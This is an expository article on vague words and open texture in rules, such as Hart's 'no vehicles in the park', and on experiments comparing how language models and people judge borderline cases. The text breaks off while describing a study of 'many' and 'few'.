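# How language models apply stated rules to borderline cases and new kinds of things

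## Rules, vague words and unforeseen cases

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and its training on a large amount of human writing enables it to answer questions put in plain words. People, including judges, now ask such programs about rules. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, consulted ChatGPT in a dispute over whether fitting a trampoline into the ground counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the case. The difficulty in that dispute is much older than computers, because rules consist of ordinary words, whose meanings have unclear limits.

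The stock example comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), who imagined, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could communicate with it, and that around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. In the penumbra, a judge can use logic to work out what follows if a bicycle is a vehicle, but not to decide whether it is one.

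A car is a clear case. A bicycle is a borderline case because competent speakers hesitate or disagree over it even though they know all there is to know about bicycles, and a closer look at the bicycle will not help them. Now suppose someone walks into the park with a knee-high, four-legged robot that carries parcels, and nobody had imagined such a thing when the council passed the rule. People may hesitate here too, but for a different reason. They have argued about bicycles and have habits of talking about them, but they have no such habits for the robot.

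The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this second kind of gap "open texture" in 1945. According to *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann asked what one should say of a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, or of a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation. Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother", which was never a vague word. But once one woman can supply the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up, the old use of the word doesn't determine which is the real mother.

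Waismann held that more precise rules can remove vagueness but not open texture. A council can add that "vehicle" includes bicycles, just as a club can declare that "tall" means at least 1.835 metres, but nobody can list in advance what has not yet occurred to anyone. Philosophers disagree about how sharply the two can be separated. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann was wrong to treat open texture as the mere possibility of vagueness, and that he confused what a word means with what we can know. Others exempt words such as "gold" from open texture, arguing that they refer to whatever science finds the stuff to be. That exemption does not cover "vehicle", a word for things that people make and sort for their own purposes.

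Hart applied the term to law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he traced the problem to our ignorance of future facts, which leaves our aims only partly formed. The council that banned cars from the park had decided that quiet matters more than motorists' convenience, but it had not considered whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of children with electric toy cars. When a toy car arrives, someone has to decide, and the decision settles both the aim of the rule and the meaning of "vehicle". A judge can avoid that decision by fixing the definition in advance. Under a definition Hart considers in his 1958 paper, a vehicle is anything that normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, so electric toy cars are banned but bicycles and aeroplanes are allowed.

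A rule can give the wrong result even in a clear case when its wording conflicts with its purpose. The American lawyer Lon Fuller asked Hart how his rule against vehicles in the park would apply to a military truck that patriots want to mount on a pedestal there as a war memorial. Schauer recounts the exchange in the *New York University Law Review*. Experimenters have since tested people and models on rule-breaking cases of this kind.

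### What would a correct verdict be?

A vague predicate is a word such as "tall" or "heap" that has clear cases, clear non-cases and no agreed point between them. Its extension, the set of things to which a speaker applies it, seems to have no sharp boundary. Philosophers illustrate this with a sorites series (from the Greek *soros*, a heap), a row of cases that runs from a clear case to a clear non-case, each slightly different from the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) explains the puzzle and the main replies to it.

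Take a row of 501 men, the first 200 centimetres tall, each of the others one millimetre shorter than the man before him, and the last 150 centimetres. Write T(n) for "the man n millimetres shorter than the first is tall". The argument has two premises:

- T(0).
- For every n, if T(n) then T(n+1).

After five hundred steps, it follows that a man of 150 centimetres is tall. The second premise, which the philosopher Crispin Wright named the tolerance principle, is that a tiny difference never changes whether the word applies. It looks undeniable, because denying it means accepting that a single millimetre divides the tall from the rest. But any person or model that must answer "tall" or "not tall" for each man in the row will either break the principle somewhere or end up calling the 150-centimetre man tall. A word like "vehicle" is more complicated because objects do not vary along one scale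 as heights do, so speakers must also decide which features matter and how much.

Theories of borderline cases fall into three main families, which disagree on the right answer about the bicycle.

Epistemicists hold that borderline cases have right answers that nobody can know. On this view, "vehicle" has a sharp boundary, but people don't know where it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender, argues that speakers' dispositions to use a word fix its boundary, but we can never survey all those dispositions, and we don't know the function that leads from them to the boundary. A person who gives the correct verdict close to the boundary does so by luck. The view keeps ordinary logic intact, with every sentence either true or false. But it requires a hidden boundary, fixed by a function that we could not recognise if we found it, and even its defenders grant that this is hard to believe.

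Supervaluationists hold that our use of a word leaves several admissible ways to make it precise, rather than fixing one hidden line. Some of these ways count bicycles as vehicles and others do not. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "A bicycle is a vehicle" is therefore neither true nor false, and the correct verdict is neither yes nor no. Still, "a bicycle either is or is not a vehicle" is true, because it holds wherever one draws the line. The theory rejects the tolerance principle in the same way, because every admissible way of making a word precise draws a line somewhere, though they do not all draw it in the same place. Critics find it strange that "there is a last tall man in the row" can be true when it is not true of any particular man that he is the last. They also point out that the border between the definite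 cases and the others is itself blurred.

Degree theories resolve the paradox by letting truth vary between 0 and 1, so that "a bicycle is a vehicle" might be true to degree 0.6. In one standard system, when A is truer than B, the sentence "if A then B" falls short of full truth by the difference between them. If the degree to which the men are tall drops evenly from 1 to 0 along the row, each step of the argument is true to degree 0.998, and five hundred small shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. One objection is that it is unclear what a degree of truth is, or what would make it 0.6 and not 0.61. Another is that two reddish patches that differ in both hue and brightness may not be comparable in how red they are.

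So an unqualified yes for the bicycle may be right by luck, a mistake or an overstatement, depending on which of the three theories is correct. Experiments on language models will not settle that question, so researchers who want to test models on borderline cases have had to find standards that do not depend on the answer.

### Getting a verdict out of a model

Before making any comparison, a researcher has to get a verdict from the model, usually by collecting its answers, asking it for a rating, or reading the probabilities from which it produces its answers.

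A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around it then draws one token. The draw depends on a setting called temperature. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities, so a model that gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3 will answer yes about 70 times in 100. At temperature 0.5, it answers yes about 84 times in 100, and as the temperature approaches 0, the share of yes answers approaches 100%.

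The spread of a model's answers matters for vague words, because a single best answer looks the same whether the model's probabilities are 99 to 1 or 51 to 49. To measure that spread, the legal scholars Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, whether each of 25 objects was a vehicle. They set the temperature to 1 and asked each question 100 times. They chose not to use the stronger GPT-4, fearing that its greater accuracy would come with less variety. Even 100 runs give only an estimate: if the model's true probability of answering "yes" is 70%, the count will usually fall between 61 and 79. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* raises a related worry that relying on a model could bypass the way judges ordinarily consider several readings of a contested word, such as whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under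 a park ban, and give reasons for choosing one.

Reading the probabilities directly removes that noise. The researcher divides the probability of the "yes" token by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Not every company exposes these numbers, and Engel and McAdams report that they were not readily available for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The division can also mislead. If a model puts 0.14 on "yes", 0.06 on "no" and 0.80 on openings such as "It depends", the result is 70 per cent yes, even though the model would usually have said something else.

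The remaining method is to ask for a rating, say from 1 to 7, of how far the object is a vehicle. Ratings can show hesitation that a yes or no cannot, but *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) points out that we cannot tell whether a model's "6 out of 10" means the same as a person's. Two of the studies in that article avoid this problem by testing only whether the judgments of models and people shift in the same direction when the facts of a case change.

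The results depend on the method. When Engel and McAdams asked a plain yes-or-no question, GPT-3.5 Turbo separated obvious from doubtful objects, but much less finely than people did. It always classified 11 of the 25 objects as vehicles and three as non-vehicles, and it was fairly sure about a wheelchair, a toy car and a drone, though people were far more hesitant about these. Its answers matched people's best when the prompt asked what it believed people would answer and had it reply on a rating scale. But a model can predict how others would classify a drone without classifying it that way itself when asked to apply the rule.

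The kind of model also matters. The first stage of training produces a base model, which only predicts the next piece of text. Given "Is a bicycle a vehicle?" it may continue with an answer or with four more quiz questions, since its training text contains both. Researchers therefore write the prompt so that "yes" or "no" is the natural next word, and compare the probabilities of the two words. Further training, on example answers and on ratings of answers, turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model, such as ChatGPT or GPT-3.5 Turbo, which replies to what the user asks. This training can shift the probabilities, which weakens one step in Engel and McAdams's argument. They base their confidence on the hundreds of billions of words the model learned from, but the model they queried had since been trained further on how to answer.

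Critics on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, objected more bluntly that the "probability" in such work is only the chance that GPT will reply yes. Engel and McAdams use it as a stand-in for the views of the population, and whether it is a good one has to be checked against actual people's views.

### Agreement and consistency

The French mathematician Émile Borel wrote in 1907 that questions about whether a word like "heap" applies are badly put if they demand a yes or no, according to the entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A test made of borderline cases cannot have an answer key, so researchers cannot use it to measure calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right, and they measure two other things instead.

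One standard for judging models' answers is agreement with human consensus, the share of people asked who say that the word or rule applies. For "vehicle", the usual source is a 2020 survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, in which 2,835 people judged the 25 objects that Engel and McAdams later gave to GPT. For insurance contracts, the source is a set of short written scenarios, each with a policy term, its definition and a claim. In one, Steve's car insurance covers damage to the car or to its accessories while they are in or on it, and readers say whether the policy covers his claim. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) uses those human judgments as the standard for models. Consensus does not guarantee truth, however. An epistemicist will say that the majority may be on the wrong side of the line. A degree theorist should not read 60 per cent agreement as "true to degree 0.6", because that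 figure could come from 60 people who firmly agree and 40 who firmly disagree, or from a hundred people who are all unsure.

The other measure is consistency, which is whether a model gives the same verdict when a question is repeated or reworded without changing its meaning. Measuring it requires no human data. People aren't perfectly consistent either. They disagree with one another about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and they can change their own answers when asked again.

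The two measures can give completely different results. The invented figures below show the percentage of yes answers for four objects, from people and from two models. Each model gets the question in two wordings, "Is it a vehicle?" (A) and "Does it count as a vehicle?" (B).

| Object | People | Model 1, A | Model 1, B | Model 2, A | Model 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 70 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 40 |
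| Bicycle | 60 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 30 |
| Skateboard | 40 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 10 |
| Toy car | 30 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 0 |

Model 1 gives the same answers under both wordings, but they differ from the human figures by 42.5 points on average. Hart's judge with the frozen definition would be just as consistent. Model 2's answers, averaged over the two wordings, match the human figures exactly for all four objects (70, 60, 40 and 30). But each figure is 60 points lower under wording B than under wording A. If the majority answer is the verdict, wording A keeps all four objects out of the park and wording B lets all four in, which a test with only one wording would not reveal.

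How closely a model appears to agree with people also depends on the measure used. Many studies report a correlation, which can be high when a model ranks the objects as people do, even if its numbers are very different from theirs. The correlation between Model 1 and the people in the table is about 0.95, although Model 1 would ban a toy car nine times in ten and most people would not. A high correlation therefore cannot show that a model would ban the same objects as people.

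*Speaking of Language* (2026) describes experiments on legal interpretation in which the strongest commercial models were less sensitive to the framing of the question than smaller ones. Their answers correlated somewhat with human judgments, but they still sometimes gave an implausible answer when asked for a plain yes or no.

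## Verdicts along a series of small changes

People sorting a real sorites series stop applying the word somewhere in the middle, rather than following the paradox to its conclusion, and they disagree about where to stop.

Huang (2012), in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, gave 40 native English speakers at the University of Cambridge an online questionnaire with six vague descriptions, such as withered leaves, ripe tomatoes and long table candles. For each description, participants saw seven pictures at once, in shuffled order, and ticked those that fitted. Three pictures were clear cases, three were clear non-cases and one lay between them. Huang spaced the pictures evenly by shifting their hue or cutting stills from a time-lapse video at equal intervals. Half of the participants saw steps of ten units and the other half steps of five. The table shows the percentage who ticked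 each picture, averaged over the six descriptions.

| Picture | Steps of ten | Steps of five |
|---|---|---|
| Clearest case | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| Second clear case | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| Third clear case | 75.8 | 60.8 |
| Borderline picture | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| Each clear non-case | under 7 | under 7 |

Huang reasoned that if the tolerance principle governed how people use words, they would keep applying the word further along the row when the steps were smaller. Instead, the share had already dropped to 60.8% by the third picture of the finer series, and Huang concluded that the sorites paradox is close to a pseudo-problem for actual language use. The figures support a weaker conclusion. The third picture was only five units from the borderline picture in the finer series, against ten in the coarser one, so it was a less clear case. Over the ten units just before the borderline picture, the share fell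 by 47 points in one step in the coarser series and by 51 points over two steps in the finer series. Halving the step roughly halved the average change per step, which is compatible with the idea that makes the paradox attractive, that a small enough step changes hardly anyone's verdict.

Huang also estimated where individuals stopped by subtracting each percentage from the one before it. In the finer series, about 27.5% stopped after the second picture, 23% after the third and 32% after the borderline one. This method works only if everyone who ticked a picture also ticked all the clearer ones, but some people did not. For dark chocolate, 65% ticked one piece and 75% ticked the next, less clear piece.

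The neighbouring pictures also affected the verdicts. In a second experiment, with 60 students, Huang kept the same borderline picture but made the clear cases more or less similar to it. The share who accepted it ranged from about 32% to 47%, and was highest when it resembled the clear cases. The difference was statistically significant but modest (p = 0.037), and it did not appear for the tomatoes or the candles.

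These were pictures, whereas a language model usually gets a description. In *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024) ran an experiment closer to that situation. They gave each of 295 online participants one of 12 adjectives and the measurements of eight items, such as the heights of eight students, and asked them to rate on a slider how well the adjective applied to each item. For words like "tall", participants did not all agree on a point where the adjective began to apply. Even for words like "full", whose scale has a natural end point, the ratings did not jump at that point.

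### How harmless steps add up

A small calculation shows how disagreement of this kind turns a row of sharp verdicts into a smooth curve. Suppose that each person has a threshold for "tall", a height above which he or she says yes, and that the thresholds in a population follow a bell curve with a mean of 180 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5. (The mean would be different for basketball players.) The share of people who call a man of height *h* tall is the share whose threshold lies below *h*:

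share(*h*) = Φ((*h* − 180) / 5)

Here Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Height (cm) | (*h* − 180) / 5 | Share who say "tall" |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | −1 | 15.9% |
| 180 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 181 | 0.2 | 57.9% |
| 185 | 1 | 84.1% |

At the steepest part of the curve, a difference of one centimetre changes the verdict of about eight people in a hundred. A difference of one millimetre, the step in the row of 501 men, changes the verdict of about eight in a thousand. The other 992 give the same verdict on both neighbours, and anyone who polled them on that pair would report that the difference doesn't matter. Yet over the hundred steps from 175 to 185 centimetres, the majority goes from a firm no to a firm yes. Each person breaks the tolerance principle exactly once, at a step where almost nobody else changes their verdict.

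The same curve could also arise if nobody has a fixed threshold and each person has a 58% chance of saying yes to a man of 181 centimetres. Group percentages cannot distinguish these two possibilities. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask the same person about many heights, or about the same height more than once, and then the order of the questions starts to matter.

### Order of presentation

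In what philosophers call a forced march, someone must give a verdict on each case of a sorites series in turn. Égré's *Soritical Series and Fisher Series* discusses an experiment by Lindsey, Brown and Raffman in which people went through colours between blue and green and could answer "blue", "green" or "?". Whichever judgment they started with lasted longer, so they switched at a different point when going from blue to green than when going from green to blue. This persistence is called hysteresis. In the height example above, people working up from short men might behave as if the mean threshold were 182 centimetres, and people working down from tall men as if it were 178. A man of 180 centimetres would then be tall for 34% of the first group and 66% of the second.

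One explanation is that people who are unsure stick to what they have already said. Égré thinks this may not be the whole explanation, and points to a display of flickering dots that viewers see as moving either up and down or from side to side. Viewers are never in doubt about which motion they see, but the point at which it switches still depends on the direction in which the display has been changing. If the same holds for colours, the shades in the middle support both answers, and the earlier cases determine which one people give. Égré admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a reddish orange does not alternate between red and orange as one looks at it.

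Order effects in people do not always go in the same direction. *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* reports two studies in which people sorted coloured squares from green to blue and from yellow to orange. The studies tested for hysteresis but mainly found the reverse, called enhanced contrast, in which people gave up the first category earlier than they otherwise would. *Hysteresis and adaptation* used images that gradually turn into other images, and its analysis found hysteresis in every participant but the opposing pull away from what came before in only some. So there is no single human order effect to check a model against, and finding that a model's verdicts persist along a row of heights does not show whether people's verdicts would.

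### Early models in the borderline region

*Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) was the first careful comparison of people and neural networks on graded cases. It tested LXMERT, a 2019 model that answers questions about photographs, on questions from two standard collections, VQA and GQA, that contained "sunny", "cloudy", "new", "old", "adult" and "young". People rated the pictures on a slider from "no" to "yes".

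LXMERT scored well overall, and on VQA pictures about which all ten annotators agreed, it was right at least 99.67% of the time for every word. On pictures that divided them, about half of the total, its accuracy for "sunny" fell to 69.78%. Some fall was unavoidable because borderline cases have no agreed correct answer, so the pattern of answers across pictures is better evidence. When the researchers ordered the pictures by average human rating, the ratings formed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and climbs through the middle, but LXMERT's probabilities were almost all close to 0 or 1.

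To measure the difference, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted the curve 1/(1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀))) to both sets of answers, where *x*₀ is the midpoint and *k* the steepness. Human ratings lay close to the fitted curve, with errors about a tenth as large as those for random numbers. LXMERT's errors were about as large as the random ones. This is worse than overconfidence, because a model that switched its answer once, abruptly, along the ordered pictures would have fitted well, since a very steep sigmoid is nearly a step. LXMERT's confident answers in the middle of the row were often on the wrong side, so a "yes" could fall between two "no"s.

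Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tried text alone. They paired common nouns with their own dictionary definitions or with those of related words, and trained small classifiers on top of three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) to tell true pairs from false. Ten people rated 96 of the sentences. They report a fitting error of 0.051 for people and 0.326 for random data, with every model close to the random figure or above it. The classifiers still sorted true from false much better than chance, so here too the models scored respectably even though their pattern of answers differed from people's.

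The researchers had hoped that a model might learn intermediate probabilities from many yes-or-no labels, but it did not. The human results are open to question because the smooth curve came from sliders, which invite people to hedge, and because the researchers had excluded picture raters who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. The pictures were also not a sorites series in the strict sense, since neighbouring photographs of the sky differ in many things besides cloud.

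### How many grains make a heap

An online post from November 2025 applied the method of reading probabilities to the oldest example, the heap of sand. The experiment tested several openly available language models on piles of 1 to 100 million grains and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The work was informal, with no human comparison group or peer review, but it is one of the few attempts to trace a whole probability curve for a modern model.

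The author reports that the plain question "Is this a heap?" was useless because the models just agreed. When the prompt began with a few example questions and answers, most models, including ones from Mistral and DeepSeek, gave a sigmoid curve for the probability of "yes". The exception was Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, whose probability stayed between about 0.35 and 0.55 over almost the whole range. The author considered this the most "philosophically honest" result because people are unsure about heaps too.

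That is generous to Llama, because although people are unsure about the middle of a series, Huang's participants were close to unanimous at the ends. A hundred million grains of ordinary sand would fill roughly a bucket, and a model that is as undecided about a bucketful as about a single grain has not found the borderline region. The sigmoids also need caution, because example answers in a prompt show the model where the clear cases lie, so part of the curve may come from the experimenter. The author suspected that a better prompt existed but could not find one.

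A probability of 0.4 for "yes" also doesn't mean that a model is 40% sure that the pile is a heap, and *Prompting from the bench* warns against reading token probabilities as confidence. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. It did the reverse, having a Claude Haiku model turn vague words of intensity into numbers. Where the model settled on 0.50, the number might have been a hedge or the model's default response to any request for an increase. The study had no human baseline either, although its author plans to collect one.

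### One conversation or many

No controlled study appears to have tested a recent language model on a sorites series in both directions under two setups that test different things: a single conversation for the whole series and a new conversation for each case.

In a fresh conversation, the model receives only the question about this one man, so the men before him cannot affect the verdict and hysteresis is impossible. Repeating the question many times at each height gives the model's curve for the word. If that curve matched the one in the worked example, the model would call a man of 180 centimetres tall and a man of 181 not tall in about 21% of pairs of separate conversations (0.5 × 0.42). A person with a fixed threshold would never do this. Within one conversation, the earlier questions and answers become part of the input. The model may then repeat its last answer, react against it,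 or identify the puzzle and start to explain it. Only this arrangement resembles the forced march, so good agreement with people in separate conversations doesn't show how the model will answer a user who asks about twenty cases in a row.

A study of both could use "tall" for adult men of one named country, with heights from 170 to 190 centimetres in steps of one. The researchers would ask the model about each height in a fresh conversation, then run the whole series within single conversations in ascending, descending and shuffled order. For each order they would fit a sigmoid and find the height at which "yes" reaches 50%. The effect is the ascending threshold minus the descending one. A positive difference means hysteresis (4 centimetres in the invented example above), and a negative difference means enhanced contrast.

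The researchers can also change a model's record of its earlier answers, which they cannot do with people. They can show it the same earlier heights with the answers removed or reversed. If the shift disappears along with the answers, the model was staying consistent with its earlier answers, but if the shift remains, the earlier heights caused it.

Such an experiment must be repeated many times. Even with 100 conversations and a curve that climbs eight percentage points per centimetre, the answers at any one height locate the midpoint only to within about 1.2 centimetres. Fitting the whole curve helps, but less than it would if the 21 answers in each conversation were independent. The temperature has to stay at 1 throughout.

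"Heap" is a poor word to test because the training data include textbook discussions of the paradox. Counting grains of sand also involves numbers of different lengths, and researchers who examined the internal representations of six models found extra separation at 10 and at 100, where a number gains a digit. Heights from 170 to 190 cm avoid this problem, as they all have three digits. To compare models with people, the people would have to answer the same typed questions in the same orders, since studies of colours and images disagree even on which way presentation order shifts verdicts.

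## Words whose threshold depends on context

A threshold of 180 centimetres for "tall" may suit men in general, but almost every professional basketball player would meet it. Speakers set the threshold relative to a comparison class, the group they are comparing someone with, and they often don't say which group they mean. If a rule gives extra legroom to "tall passengers", it is unclear whether staff should compare a woman of 180 centimetres with all passengers or only with other women.

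The same holds for many other everyday words. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is warm for London weather but cold for bathwater (Johnson, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2024, *Comparing the Threshold and Prototype Model for Gradable Adjectives*). "Many" also depends on what one expects. Twenty people at a conference would hardly strike anyone as many, but twenty toddlers there might (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025, *VAQUUM*).

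Linguists usually write the meaning of such a word with a free variable θ (theta) for the threshold:

"*x* is tall" is true if height(*x*) > θ

The word "tall" determines the scale, which is height, and the context determines the threshold θ. "Taller than" needs no θ because it compares two heights directly, which explains why "tall" is vague and "taller" is not.

Kennedy's *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* shows why θ can't simply be the average of the comparison class. Suppose Kim is 90 centimetres tall and Lee is 89.5. "Kim is taller than Lee" is true, but "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds wrong. If the class contains only these two children, the average is 89.75 centimetres, so using it as the threshold would make the second sentence true. It would also make the sorites paradox too easy to dismiss, since nobody is tempted to think that a man slightly shorter than an above-average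 man must be above average too. Some linguists therefore require a height that is significantly above average, or one that stands out. These definitions fit the way people talk better, but only because "significantly" and "stands out" are vague themselves.

### How a listener could work out the threshold

If nobody states the threshold θ, listeners must infer it. *Fixing free parameters*, a textbook chapter, notes that semantic theories tend not to explain how. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed that the listener infers the person's height and the threshold at the same time, by asking why a sensible speaker would choose to say "tall".

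The model has three layers. At the bottom is an imaginary literal listener who already knows θ and takes "tall" at face value. This listener starts with the distribution of heights in the comparison class, P(*h*), rules out every height up to θ and scales up the rest:

L₀(*h* | "tall", θ) = P(*h*) / P(height > θ) if *h* > θ, and 0 otherwise

If the speaker says nothing, the literal listener simply keeps P(*h*). Next comes a speaker who knows the person's height and chooses the utterance *u* that would best inform the literal listener, minus a cost C(*u*) for the effort of speaking:

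S₁(*u* | *h*, θ) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(*h* | *u*, θ) − C(*u*)))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how strictly the speaker picks the best option. At the top is the pragmatic listener, who hears the utterance and reasons backwards about the speaker:

L₁(*h*, θ | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *h*, θ) × P(*h*) × P(θ)

P(θ) can be flat, so that the listener begins with no idea where the threshold lies.

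In a small example with invented figures, 30% of men in general are 170 centimetres tall, 40% are 180, 20% are 190 and 10% are 200. Among basketball players, 10% are 180, 20% are 190, 40% are 200, 20% are 210 and 10% are 220. The speaker can say "tall" or nothing. The cost term is 0 for saying nothing and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for saying "tall", and α is 4. Six thresholds for "tall", from 165 to 215 centimetres, are equally likely at the start.

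Let *q* be the share of the class above a given threshold. For anyone above it, the speaker's formula simplifies to a probability of 1/(1 + (2*q*)⁴) of saying "tall". After the listener hears the word, the probability of each threshold is proportional to that value times *q*, because "tall" is true only of people above the threshold. For men in general and a threshold of 185, *q* is 0.3, the speaker says "tall" with probability 0.885, and the product is 0.266. The products for the other thresholds are 0.059, 0.145 and 0.100, or zero where no man is tall enough. The total is 0.569, so a threshold of 185 has a probability of 0.266/0.569, or 47%.

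| Threshold (cm) | Men above it | Probability, men | Players above it | Probability, players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 8% |
| 175 | 70% | 25% | 100% | 8% |
| 185 | 30% | 47% | 90% | 11% |
| 195 | 10% | 18% | 70% | 20% |
| 205 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 215 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 14% |

Changing only the comparison class moves the most probable threshold for "tall" from 185 centimetres for men in general to 205 for players. A man of 190 centimetres has an 82% probability of being above the threshold for men in general and a 28% probability of being above the one for players. Hearing that a man is tall also raises the listener's estimate of his height from 181 to about 191 centimetres, or from 200 to about 209 if he is a player.

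Two pressures keep the threshold from being very low or very high. A very low threshold would make "tall" true of nearly everyone, so the speaker would gain little by saying it. A very high threshold would make the word informative, but hardly anyone would meet it. The documentation of Linglib, a library of formalised linguistic theories, describes the result as a peak at an intermediate value. The listener remains unsure of θ, so a single listener's judgments along a row of men form a smooth curve, as a whole population's did in the earlier example.

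The model takes the comparison class as given, although choosing the class is often the hard part, as with the tall passenger. Its results also depend on settings that nobody can observe directly. If the example included no penalty for saying "tall", the most probable threshold for men would drop from 185 to 175 centimetres.

Some words, such as "full" and "straight", have roughly the same threshold whatever they describe. Kennedy calls them absolute adjectives. One explanation is that their scales have end points, which speakers can easily coordinate on. Lassiter and Goodman's explanation relies on experience: many of the nails people see are straight or nearly straight, so the inferred threshold is close to perfect straightness. Kennedy notes that their account makes such words "less absolute". This fits Cremers and Kalvelyte's finding that people's ratings for words like "full" did not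 jump at the end of the scale.

### Thresholds or typical examples

According to the rival prototype account, which doesn't use θ, people remember typical cases of "cold" and "warm" and apply the word whose typical case is nearer. Johnson and colleagues tested the two accounts on 98 native English speakers, using four pairs of words in fixed settings: short and tall for men, young and old for people, slow and fast for cycling to work in London, and cold and warm for a summer's day in London. Participants judged 30 values for each pair on a slider and another 30 as true or false. They also said where each word begins to apply and which values they found typical.

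The researchers turned typical values into degrees by drawing one typical value for each word at random, checking which was closer to the case, and repeating this 10,000 times. If someone gives 8, 10 and 12 degrees as typical of a cold summer's day and 20, 22 and 24 as typical of a warm one, six of the nine possible pairs put a day of 16.5 degrees closer to the warm value, so the day is warm to degree 0.67. The threshold version drew from the person's reported thresholds and counted how often the case exceeded them.

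Both versions predicted the judgments well. When the researchers pooled everyone's answers, the threshold version had the smaller error for all four pairs, but for most individuals the difference was close to zero. Johnson and colleagues rely on descriptive statistics and on inspecting the curves, so this small advantage is weak evidence for the threshold version. The two accounts are hard to tell apart on a single scale, because the midpoint between a typical cold day and a typical warm day works exactly like a threshold. Their predictions should differ more for a word like "vehicle", which has no single scale.

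For language models, most experiments have used the threshold account, because it gives researchers a number to compare.

### Strong for a beginner

Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, asked whether a language model could produce in one step the kind of threshold that Lassiter and Goodman's listener computes. They tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI coding model now several generations old. Its prompt contained a short program describing a tug-of-war game in which players' strengths follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. The model had to translate sentences about a player named Jack into the program's language. "Jack is strong" becomes a statement that his strength exceeds some number, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each multiple of ten from 0 to 100. Sixty people, thirty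 for each of two experiments, set the threshold for the same sentences with a slider.

The first experiment varied the description. The model placed most of its probability above 50 for "strong" and shifted it higher for "very strong", as people did. It did worse with negation and with "weak". In the "strong" set, its answers matched people's for only half of the negated sentences. In the set built around "weak" and "not strong", where the number is an upper limit, the model usually set the limit too high and matched people only on the control sentence, "Jack has at most average strength".

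The second experiment varied the comparison class. The program now described three leagues, with mean strengths of 30 for beginners, 50 for intermediates and 70 for professionals. Each sentence called Jack either "very strong" or "at least average" and identified his league by name, by a synonym such as "novice", or by a hint such as "someone new to the game". The model's thresholds matched people's for 17 of the 18 sentences, including all those that used a name or a synonym.

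Lipkin and colleagues counted a match when the distance between the model's distribution of thresholds and people's was smaller than one would expect if the numbers were in random order. Two distributions that peak in roughly the same place can pass that test and still differ a good deal. The researchers also sharpened or flattened each of the model's distributions with a setting fitted to people's answers on the other sentences, so the model's spread depended partly on those answers.

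The prompt also stated the mean strength of each league. The result shows that the model could link "novice" to the beginners' league and use the stated mean, but a person who hears "tall for a jockey" has to know roughly how tall jockeys are. The result also doesn't show how models from 2026 would behave. A direct test would give models and people the same height and vary only the group, with no averages in the prompt. In the invented example above, changing only the group lowered the figure for a man of 190 centimetres from 82% to 28%.

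### "Many" and "few"

"Many" often has a threshold too, a share of the total above which it applies. The threshold for "more than half" is fixed at 50%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of expression in *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?* Because language models learn from how people use words, one might expect them to handle loose, conventional meanings like that of "many" better than exact ones that require arithmetic.

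In a typical question, Zhang and colleagues stated that 234 of 500 balls were yellow and asked whether "many" of the balls were yellow. They tested "many", "few", "more than half" and "less than half", using 25 totals between 10 and 1,000 and ten kinds of object. They recruited 100 people for each expression and excluded 38 of the 400 for failing attention checks. The 15 models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in base and instruction-tuned versions. For each expression, the researchers found the share of yellow objects at which the majority answer switched between yes and no, and compared the models' switching points with people's.

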